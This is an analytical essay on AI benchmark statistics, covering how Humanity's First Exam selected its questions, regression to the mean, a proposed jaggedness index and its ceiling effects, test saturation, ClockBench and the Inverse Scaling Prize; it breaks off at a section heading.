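Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of 23 simple skills from social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They wrote new draft questions for each skill, and five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) attempted each draft four times. A draft could become a seed, the starting question for a family, if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong.

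This is a weak filter. If every model has failure rate p on a question and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^20. At a failure rate of 5%, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Humanity's Last Exam required every model to miss an exact-answer question on one attempt each. With the same five models and the same failure rate, the chance of that is about three in ten million.

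The table also covers the filter for variants, the reworded versions of each seed, which allowed 28 attempts.

| Failure rate of every model | Chance of passing with 20 attempts | Chance of passing with 28 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 25% |
| 2% | 33% | 43% |
| 5% | 64% | 76% |
| 10% | 88% | 95% |

One unreliable model could also be enough for a question to qualify. If four of the models never missed it and Flash-Lite missed it 30% of the time, the question would qualify 76% of the time.

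A single miss in 20 attempts is little evidence of a weakness. If we treat the five models as interchangeable and use the earlier beta distribution for failure rates (a = 0.2, b = 1.8), the expected failure rate after one miss in 20 attempts is 1.2/22, or about 5%, compared with 40% after a miss on the only attempt.

Kelly and colleagues also required each seed to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and shocking if a leading model failed it. The last requirement favours striking failures, which Marcus and Davis also favoured when they picked their GPT-3 examples. In all, 321 seeds qualified.

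### From 321 seeds to 136 families

The researchers next wrote variants of each seed, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keeping the task the same. They added two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, to the panel, and a variant again qualified if at least one model missed it. They produced four qualifying variants for all but six of the 321 seeds.

Four people then tried each of the remaining 315 seeds without a calculator or other aids, and the researchers kept the 251 that at least three people solved. People were right 80.3% of the time on all 315 seeds and 90.8% on the 136 that reached the final test. The higher figure is partly luck, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the seeds and to calculate the score.

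Applied to success rates, the beta formula with a = 4 and b = 1 predicts that all four people will solve 50% of the seeds and exactly three will solve another 29%. The actual shares were 50.5% and 29.2%. The final test contains 86 seeds that all four people solved and 50 that three solved. New people would be expected to solve 8/9 of the first group and 7/9 of the second, or 85% overall. So about six points of the 90.8% success rate probably come from selection.

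A quality audit then removed 115 of the 251 families (46%) because the seed or at least two variants had an ambiguity, a wrong answer, a grading problem or a change in the task. As with Humanity's Last Exam, searching for questions that models fail had turned up many faulty ones. The audit seems to have caught most of them, since Claude Fable 5.2 later reviewed the wrong answers on the final test and flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

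Finally, the researchers dropped one variant from each family. They chose to drop one in which the audit had found a fault or, if there was none, a redundant variant that models had answered correctly most often.

### Results on new attempts

Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on every final prompt, without tools such as web search. The models used in selecting the prompts answered correctly on most attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5%, about what new people could be expected to score on the seeds.

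A prompt could qualify because Flash-Lite missed it, and GPT-5.5 may have answered it correctly from the start, so that result does not mean that 84.5% of GPT-5.5's own failures had vanished. The four original panel models with published scores were wrong on 27% of attempts on average, so the set can't consist entirely of prompts that every model misses 5% of the time. Some prompts were hard for some of these models, but an average doesn't show how many of the others qualified only because a model made a chance error.

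The new runs do show how often a failure on these prompts repeats. If q is a model's failure rate on a prompt, the share of its failures that would recur on all of the next three attempts is the average of q⁴ divided by the average of q. That equals

(1 − pass@4) / (1 − pass@1).

The share that would recur on a single retest depends on the average of q², as before. The published scores don't give that average directly, but pass^4, the average of (1 − q)^4, narrows the share to a range of a few points. The table rounds the single-retest shares to the nearest five points.

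| Model | On a selection panel | Right on one attempt | Failures that recur on one retest | Failures that recur on all of the next three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 84.5% | 80% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.6% | 65% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Variants only | 71.3% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Yes | 64.7% | 75% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 60.0% | 85% | 78% |
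| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | 97.8% | 95% | 94% |

If Gemini 3.1 Pro took the test twice, it would pass about a third of the prompts it failed the first time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model overall, would pass almost none of the prompts it had failed, because about 11 prompts that it failed every time account for some 90% of its wrong answers.

### All 16 attempts right

The main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right on a family of four prompts, with four attempts at each, which makes it stricter than pass@1. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 86.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 main models, 18.6%.

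Kelly and colleagues estimated this score for each prompt as the chance that four answers drawn from its six runs would all be right. A prompt scores one third if one of the six answers is wrong, and one fifteenth if two are. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so a single wrong answer in 24 lowers it by two thirds.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on this measure because its errors fell on so few prompts. If they had been spread evenly over all the prompts, its 97.8% success rate would have given it about 70% (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70).

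At the other extreme, Kelly and colleagues report the chance of at least one right answer in the 16 attempts. Eleven of the top 12 models scored 100% and the other scored 99.3%, so the researchers conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. But a family counts as solved if the model answers any one of its four prompts correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% even though it failed about 11 prompts on every attempt, so the score doesn't show that a model could have solved the prompts it failed.

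### Constant and intermittent failures

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score on the strict measure came from prompts a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts it failed one to five times.

Wrong answers do not split evenly in this way. The strict measure penalizes a single slip heavily, so intermittent errors make up a larger share of the shortfall than of all wrong answers. Six runs also sort prompts imperfectly. A model that fails a prompt 80% of the time fails all six runs 26% of the time, and so appears to always fail it. A model that fails a prompt 5% of the time passes all six runs 74% of the time, and so appears to never fail it.

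Kelly and colleagues also tested whether a model that fails one prompt tends to fail the others in the same family. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between families. At 0, a model's result on one prompt wouldn't help predict its results on the others in the family, and at 1, all four results would always match. For the top 12 models, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20.

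In terms of failures, if m is the mean failure rate and r is the correlation, a model that has failed one prompt will fail a given sibling with probability

m + r(1 − m).

This is the recurrence formula m + v/m again, with the variance v written as r × m(1 − m). At a mean failure rate of 10%, correlations of 0.09 and 0.20 give recurrence rates of 18% and 28%. So the model would answer the sibling correctly at least seven times in ten.

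Repeating the same question gives a much higher correlation. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 16 models tried to solve 99 recent programming problems five times with each of two prompts. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. About 80% of the problems were solved in all five runs or in none. The runs used a low temperature, which reduces variation, but HFE's own results are similar. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between attempts at the same prompt.

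Many of these failures are therefore stable but narrow. They recur on the exact prompt and usually vanish when someone rewords it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simple arithmetic. It tested three small models on several school maths problems, each in about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when a particular fraction was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of a Qwen maths model came when the recipe had one part water. The model repeatedly converted cups to teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.

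The link between similar questions can be stronger. *MortarBench* (2026), a test on mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents. Models that got the first version wrong were 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as models that got the first right. The low end of that range is close to HFE's result, where correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 at a mean failure rate of 10% make a failure on a sibling 2.0 to 3.5 times as likely. Even a "weak" correlation can therefore mean that failing one prompt more than doubles the risk of failing the next, although that risk stays low.

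### Different models, same prompt

In HFE, different models tended to fail the same prompt in a family. If failures were mostly chance, they would tend to fail different ones. In families where at least three models failed, Kelly and colleagues found that the worst prompt received 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% they would expect if each model's failures fell on a random prompt.

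In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three prompts together produced only 11 wrong answers. A weakness shared by many models is a more likely cause than a wrong official answer, because the family had passed a manual check for ambiguity and for consistency between its prompts. The weakness may be as narrow as a single arrangement of objects.

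### Mistakes in reading images

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned these labels after looking at one wrong answer for each prompt that a model failed. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling and classed 72% as visual errors.

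Visual errors seem to be mostly stable across runs. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models three times each on 300 images, asking them to follow paths and give a sequence of eight colours. Agreement between a model's runs on which images it got right was 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time. With so many possible sequences, independent slips would almost never match.

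Extra reasoning also helped much less with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strict 16-attempt measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. More reasoning can catch a slip in a procedure but does little if the model has misread the image.

People and models had opposite strengths. On the 315 candidate seeds, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). On the seeds in the final test, the 18 models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. The human and model scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers picked questions that models failed and then removed those that people found hard. But the five models used in writing the questions also did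 worse on vision than on the mathematical and rule-following tasks across all 315 candidates, so the later removal of hard questions did not create the reversal. This is good evidence that models' abilities are still uneven, at least on questions written to make them fail.

### Why HFE can't isolate regression to the mean

Measuring regression for GPT-5.5 would require knowing which prompts it missed during selection and what share of those it missed again later. Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that at least one panel model missed, and they didn't publish the selection runs. They also give no results for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the original five models.

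HFE has no control items either. The drafts that all five models answered correctly 20 times out of 20 could have provided some. Together with the drafts that qualified, they would have formed an unfiltered set for testing later models.

Dropping the easiest variants makes the effect of chance harder to see. A prompt that got in through one unlucky answer would usually have a high success rate afterwards, so it was likely to be dropped. The final set therefore probably contains fewer flukes than the first filters let through, and the published scores are lower than they would have been otherwise.

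Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected prompts "to expose model blind spots" rather than sampling everyday questions. They note that 16 of the 18 main models came out after they had finished collecting prompts, and that these models did about equally well on seeds and variants. The release dates are a good answer to one objection, because a model that didn't yet exist couldn't have failed a prompt by chance during collection. But the researchers also used outputs from the evaluated models in the audit and in choosing which variants to drop, so the selection was not completely independent of the newer models. The similar scores on seeds and variants are weaker evidence, because both had to pass nearly the same filter.

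The panel models' lasting weaknesses could still bias comparisons between old and new models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, 13.3 points above GPT-5.5, and some of that gap could be because GPT-5.5 was on the panel and GPT-6.2 Astra was not. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model that was also not on the panel, gives a rough idea of how much. It scored 87.2%, only 2.7 points above GPT-5.5. If being on the panel had lowered GPT-5.5's score by many points, GPT-5.6 Sol should have had a larger lead. GPT-5.6 Sol may share some of GPT-5.5's weaknesses, and each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, but most of GPT-6.2 Astra's gain is probably real improvement.

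Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise, because the researchers wrote new questions and published none until November. They have since released 28 families and kept 108 private, so comparing later models' gains on the two groups could reveal leaks or targeted repair. They did not choose the public families at random, so the comparison should measure change from today's gap between the two groups.

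*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding new tasks that leading models fail. Requiring each failure to recur on new attempts would exclude most slips, as it would in Legg's proposed search for tasks that an AGI candidate fails.

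## A measure of unevenness that falls when a test runs out of room

On Humanity's First Exam, people did better on visual questions than on mathematical ones, and models did the reverse. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed the jaggedness index, a single number for such differences that researchers could track from one model to the next. The index is meant to fall when models' abilities become more even, but it can also fall because a model's score in its best subject has almost reached the maximum.

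### How the index works

The index compares a model's score on each task with human scores on the same task. If x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread), the standardized score is

z = (x − μ)/σ.

A model with z = 2 is two human standard deviations above the human average. Morris and colleagues then clip z at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

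J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²],

where z̄ is their average. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them, scores 0. With only two tasks, J is simply half the difference between the two scores.

The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong school students, with 15 points available. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

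| | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 (0) | 64.2% (0) | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (2.29) | 75% (0.47) | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues read the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 as Gemini "becoming smoother". They offer the numbers only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later research. The example still matters because an index built on many more tests would have the same problem if some of them were nearly solved.

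### Little room in one subject and a lot in the other

Full marks in mathematics give z = (15 − 6.24)/3.5, or 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99, so the next model could gain at most 0.51. In visual reasoning the maximum is 1.57, which allowed a gain of 2.59, about five times as much. Once Gemini 3 Pro had reached 75% in visual reasoning, even a perfect mathematics score would have left the index at 1.01, so most of the fall would have happened however much the model had improved at mathematics.

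A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because the maximum z-scores on the two tests differ. That difference depends entirely on how people did on the tests. A model that got every question wrong would have z-scores of −1.78 and −2.82, for an index of 0.52. So if a series of models went from no right answers to all right answers, the index would start and finish at about 0.5, whatever happened in between.

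The index also depends on the choice of human baseline. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a competition built around these puzzles, two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks. Two people are too few for a baseline, but if the human average were 97.5% with the same standard deviation, Gemini 3 Pro's index would be 1.64 instead of 0.91, and a perfect model's would be 1.20. The change between the two Gemini models would still be −0.60, since changing the average shifts both indexes equally.

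Clipping adds a second ceiling. Morris and colleagues clip scores so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't dominate the index and a task no human can do doesn't make it infinite. They concede that the limit is "somewhat arbitrary". At C = 3 it has no effect on the Gemini example, because neither test allows a z that high. But suppose a model scores 3 in coding and 0 in visual reasoning, and its successor scores 5 and 1. The difference grows from 3 to 4, so the index should rise from 1.5 to 2.0. With clipping, the successor's coding score counts as 3, and the index falls to 1.0.

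They suggest tying the limit to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile, which is a z of about 2.3. Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score was 2.29, so almost no further progress in mathematics would count. They also mention a measure based on medians, which can handle extreme scores without a fixed limit. This would remove the second ceiling but not the first, because the test would still have a top mark.

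### Equal gains on the log-odds scale

Percentages have the same problem without any human baseline. A skill at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while a skill at 50% can gain 50. One way round this is to use log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 90% chance has log-odds of 2.2. The scale has no top or bottom, and moving from 90% to 97% is about as large a step as moving from 50% to 77%.

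Suppose a model scores 90% on one skill and 50% on another, and its successor gains 1.2 in log-odds on both. The successor scores 97% and 77%. The gap has halved, from 40 percentage points to 20, although the two skills improved equally in log-odds.

The reverse happens when scores are near zero. The next table follows a series of models whose weak skill starts at 1% and whose strong skill starts at 50%. Each new model gains 1.2 in log-odds on both skills.

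| Model | Weak skill | Strong skill | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 2 | 3% | 77% | 74 |
| 3 | 10% | 92% | 82 |
| 4 | 27% | 97% | 70 |
| 5 | 55% | 99% | 44 |
| 6 | 80% | 99.7% | 19 |
| 7 | 93% | 99.9% | 7 |

Between the first two models, the weak skill gains only two points and looks stuck. This is a floor effect, the counterpart of the ceiling effect. The gap between the skills stays at 4.6 in log-odds, but someone who compared models 1 to 3 by score would see it widen and might conclude that jaggedness is lasting, while someone who compared models 4 to 7 would see it disappearing.

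A small test makes the floor effect worse. With 100 questions, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of scoring zero, where the log-odds are undefined. Log-odds also magnify luck when scores are near 0 or 100. One extra right answer out of 100 adds 0.04 to the log-odds at a score of 50, but 0.70 at a score of 98.

### No scale is the right one for every purpose

A critic could reply that log-odds are no more real than percentages. In the first example, someone who gives the model 100 tasks of each kind used to see 40 more failures on the weak skill than on the strong one and now sees 20 more, so for that user the unevenness has halved. But the model used to fail five times as often on the weak skill as on the strong one and now fails seven times as often, so measured by that ratio, the unevenness has grown.

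The Gemini example is just as ambiguous.

| Way of measuring the gain | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard deviations | 0.30 | 1.49 |
| Log-odds | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| Share of earlier errors removed | 58% | 58% |

Visual reasoning improved five times as much as mathematics, or one and a half times as much, or equally.

The critic is right that no choice of scale is neutral. Whenever both skills improve and the stronger one stays ahead, the gap narrows on some scales and widens on others. Some findings hold on every scale. If the weaker skill improves while the stronger one stays the same, the gap has narrowed. Gemini's rise from below the human average in visual reasoning to above it also holds on every scale, although a higher human baseline could change that. That rise is better evidence of a disappearing weakness than the fall in the index.

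Log-odds do have one practical argument in their favour when the question is whether abilities are converging. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest version, as *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) sets it out, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is ability and b is difficulty. This means that the log-odds of success are θ − b. A given rise in ability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds on an easy question as on a hard one. The skills at 90% and 50% could even be a single ability tested with easy questions and then with hard ones.

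A similar curve fits real results fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted one to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, giving each model one capability number and each test a difficulty and a slope. For tests with more than 25 scores, the fit explained 71% of the variation on average. The best models' capability rose at a fairly steady rate of about 0.55 units a year, although the fit used no dates. But the slopes differ between tests, so the same gain in capability can produce different gains in log-odds. The units are also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them by setting the difficulty of one old test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

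### How many tests have run out of room

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count, covering 60 text-based tests, in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a test saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest the test seems to allow. They divided the difference between the first and fifth best scores by its standard error (the size of gap to expect from chance) and called the result R. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the five scores bunch together.

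By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. The highly saturated share was 43% among tests less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, a difference that could be due to chance. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private seemed to make no difference, but only four of the tests were private.

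"Nearly half" is a rough figure and probably too high. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a test could count as saturated even if the top five models all score about 30%. They call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. To stop very large tests from dominating, they also calculate the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. A test with 2,500 questions is treated as having 50. If the top five models on it scored between 48% and 53%, it would be classed as highly saturated, even though a five-point difference over 2,500 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers sort tests into five saturation bands, and only 18% of the tests stayed in the same band when they used the full number of questions.

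The case is clearer for tests like the one in the Gemini example. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA, a doctoral-level science test, and many other classic tests of science, mathematics and coding as clearly saturated. Artificial Analysis' guide to its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. A near-perfect score on such a test shows that a model is at least that good, but not how much better it might be. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests able to set an upper limit are becoming scarce.

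### Harder questions

The obvious remedy is to make the test harder. Artificial Analysis did this in October 2026 with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. Assuming both models would also have solved the 30 dropped questions, the 11-point lead would shrink to about 6 points on the full set.

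Like the filter for Humanity's First Exam, this one lets in some chance failures, because it kept a question if any of the seven models missed it once in 35 attempts.

To make questions harder, Epoch AI advises giving up one feature of the classic tests, for instance by adding images, setting longer tasks or accepting answers that are hard to grade. Each of these takes more time and money.

Switching to a harder mathematics test would by itself change a jaggedness index, so someone would have to run the old model on the new test too and find people to take it. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses an extreme case, a test made of unsolved research problems in mathematics. Such a test leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but if nobody has solved any of the problems, the human average and standard deviation are both zero. A model that solves even one problem then gets an infinite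 z, which clipping turns into 3, the same score a model would get for solving all of them.

### Item response models

Item response models take difficulty into account, so a right answer to a hard question can count for more than one to an easy question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a version in which each question also has a discrimination value, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Scoring this way corrects much of the compression near the top of a test, as long as some questions are still hard enough to separate the models. If a model answers every question correctly, the simplest estimation method puts its ability at infinity.

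*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the estimates can also be much less precise than those for human exams with large samples, because researchers have only tens or hundreds of models from which to estimate each question's difficulty. The paper also limits "ability" to one subject area and one way of running the test.

That limit is a serious problem for measuring jaggedness. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in mathematics would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero for mathematics is arbitrary and can't be compared with the zero for visual reasoning. The human baseline that Morris and colleagues use supplies a common reference point. A better index might combine the two methods by giving people and models the same questions, estimating both groups' abilities, and expressing the models' abilities in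 human standard deviations.

A single capability number like the one Ho and colleagues use can't measure jaggedness directly, because it assumes that each model has one level of ability. The errors in its predictions are more useful. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and the Gemini models did better. If such errors shrank over time on tests where scores could still rise, that would be evidence that abilities were evening out.

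Models' answers may still distinguish them after their scores no longer do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only questions that the three best earlier models had all solved, and only correct solutions to them. An AI judge compared pairs of solutions, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model matched the average earlier one. But in mathematics and science, the method did no better than that assumption in four of ten periods. It also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way.

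### Requiring repeated success

Requiring several right answers in a row, as Humanity's First Exam does, also makes room. Suppose every question within a skill has the same failure rate and attempts are independent. A model with 99% accuracy on one skill and 95% on another would answer correctly 16 times out of 16 on 85% of questions in the first and 44% in the second, which widens the gap from four points to 41.

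The same rule pushes weaker skills down to the floor. The skills at 90% and 50% would score 19% and almost zero. After each gained 1.2 in log-odds, they would score 59% and 1%. The gap that halved on single attempts would now triple, from 19 points to 58, for the same two models. Repeated success is therefore a good way to compare two strong skills, but when one skill is strong and the other weak, it replaces a ceiling effect with a floor effect.

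## Choosing tests by their worst result, their trend or their survival

A gap can also look wider or narrower depending on which tests someone compares. A report may use the test with the worst result, contest organizers may look for tasks on which larger models do worse, and a foundation may replace each test once models solve it. Each of these rules can mislead even if every score is accurate.

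### A gold medal and a clock

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* illustrates jaggedness with two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right only 50.1% of the time.

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025. The benchmark has 180 clocks in 36 designs and 720 questions, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* describes the four questions about each clock. In one, the model has to say whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, read it. In the other three, it has to add or subtract time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone.

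Five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, with a median error of three minutes. The best of 11 models read 13.3% correctly, with a median error of an hour. Scores have risen a lot since then. The newest score in the table is from *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026).

| Results | Best model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
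| Undated, after Gemini 3 Pro's release | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| AI Index, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

A little of the early rise came from models that had already been tested. Between the first two sets of results, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13.3% to 18.9%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 8.4% to 11.1%. The test's maintainers had rerun and expanded it, so chance or a change in the test could be the cause.

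The choice of version matters more. GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%. The version of Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length scored 14.4%, and the one that doesn't scored 39.4%. A baseline taken from the long-reasoning versions would have been more than 20 points lower.

### How much of the gap comes from picking extremes

Picking the best and worst of many results produces a gap in scores even when a model's true ability is the same on every test. Suppose there are 20 such tests, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The error is about that large on ClockBench, where a score of 50% on 180 clocks has a standard error of 3.7 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 3.73 standard deviations on average, or about 15 points. If someone runs those two tests again, the expected difference is zero.

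Luck on this scale can't explain the clock result. On average, the lowest of those 20 scores would be only about 7.5 points below the model's true ability, while the best model at reading clocks in the AI Index scored 40 points below people, a gap more than ten times the standard error. The human baseline is imprecise because it comes from only five people, but it would have to be wrong by tens of points to close the gap. All 11 of the original models also did badly, with none scoring above 13.3%.

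Extremes can mislead even without measurement error. Suppose a model's true scores on different tests vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two tests picked at random will differ by about 11 points on average. The best and worst of 20 will differ by about 37 points, and the best and worst of 100 by about 50. A survey that adds tests every year will therefore find larger gaps even if the models stay the same. The clock result is good evidence of a severe weakness, but it doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities usually are.

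The two results in the AI Index also came from different companies' models. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* attributed both to "the same top-tier model", but Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, names OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High as the best clock reader. The mistake probably makes Google's model look less uneven than it was, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's current model at the time of the Olympiad, read at most 19% of the clocks. Reporting the best model's score on each test hides some of the unevenness within any one model, which reduces the exaggeration from picking extreme tests.

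Choosing the worst result makes jaggedness look greater than it typically is at the time. Later, it can make jaggedness seem to shrink faster than it does, because bad luck may have lowered the worst score and developers have a reason to work on a famous failure. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise as large as the 17 points on ClockBench between April and September 2026, since the standard error of the difference is about 5 points.

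Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because someone turned clock reading into a benchmark. A clock has a right answer, and developers can generate as many labelled examples as they like. He gives no evidence that they did so. If they did, the repair may be limited to clocks, and the models may still misread pressure gauges and other dials. Testing the old and new models on both clocks and other dials would help to settle this. Errors of position and direction were still common on Humanity's First Exam in November, so progress on clocks alone doesn't show that the wider weakness has gone.

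### A contest for tasks that got worse with size

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It ran in two rounds in 2022, and its final results came out in 2023. The models involved are long obsolete, but the contest is an unusually clear case of choosing tests by their trend.

In the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), each entrant submitted a set of questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organizers originally planned to offer a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. They also ran entries on other models, and first-round entrants could use those results to improve their tasks for the second round. Of roughly 100 submissions, 11 won third prizes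 and none won a larger prize.

One winning task consisted of ordinary multiple-choice questions with a "not" inserted. The smallest models guessed. Larger models were better at answering the original questions but often ignored the "not", so they scored below chance.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Google researchers tried the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a model family whose largest member was much larger than any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell with size and then rose again in the largest model. Four tasks kept getting worse, and one improved throughout. When the researchers added a single worked example to the prompt, none of the tasks kept getting worse, and the curves became U-shaped or flat. Adding reasoning steps turned many of the U-shaped curves into steady improvement.

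These results came from a larger model and a changed prompt, so the two should be considered separately. The six reversals occurred without a worked example. The later recoveries show that a model can fail at a task under one prompt but do it under another, as with the car wash question.

The contest's organizers also found tasks on which scores first rose with model size and then fell. They concluded that trends among smaller models are a less reliable guide to larger ones than people had thought. Either a decline or an improvement may therefore reverse as models get larger.

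### Whether the reversals were regression to the mean

Entrants chose tasks for their downward trend, so some of the trend could have been luck. The contest limited the effect of luck by requiring at least 300 questions per task. If two models each get half of 300 questions right, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4 points. Among 100 tasks where model size makes no difference, the largest fall by chance between a small model and a large one would be about 10 points on average. If entrants had tried 1,000 such tasks and submitted only those with the largest falls, the largest would still be about 13 points. Several winning tasks had more than 1,000 questions, which reduces the error further.

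The shape of a curve is weaker evidence than how far the score falls. If model size makes no difference, four models of increasing size will score in descending order by chance once in 24 tries on average. About four of 100 such tasks would show an unbroken decline, though the decline would usually be small.

So regression caused by a lucky draw of questions can explain a modest shrinking of the decline, but it poorly explains large U-shaped reversals, which are better evidence that the models changed. On the negated questions, for example, a medium-sized model may have learned the easier task of answering the question without the "not", while a larger model also learned to account for the "not".

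Selection still explains why a search like this would catch so many tasks just before they reversed. Suppose performance on a task really does follow a U-shaped curve as models get larger. The task looks like a winner if the contest's models are all on the falling part of the curve, but nobody submits it if they are all on the rising part. A follow-up with larger models will then find reversals among the winners, even though those models may have started to do worse on other tasks that nobody is following. The same thing happened in the earlier example of 10,000 questions, where the next model got different questions wrong.

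Choosing tests by a downward trend therefore initially favours the view that failures last, because it makes a widening gap look normal. Following only those tests later can favour the view that failures pass, because the old weaknesses disappear when the trends reverse. To find out how common either pattern is, researchers would have to run larger models on the losing submissions too, or on tasks chosen without regard to trend. The losing submissions are imperfect controls, because their entrants were also looking for failures, but researchers could use them to check whether new declines appeared while old ones went away.

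### Tests that are replaced when models solve them

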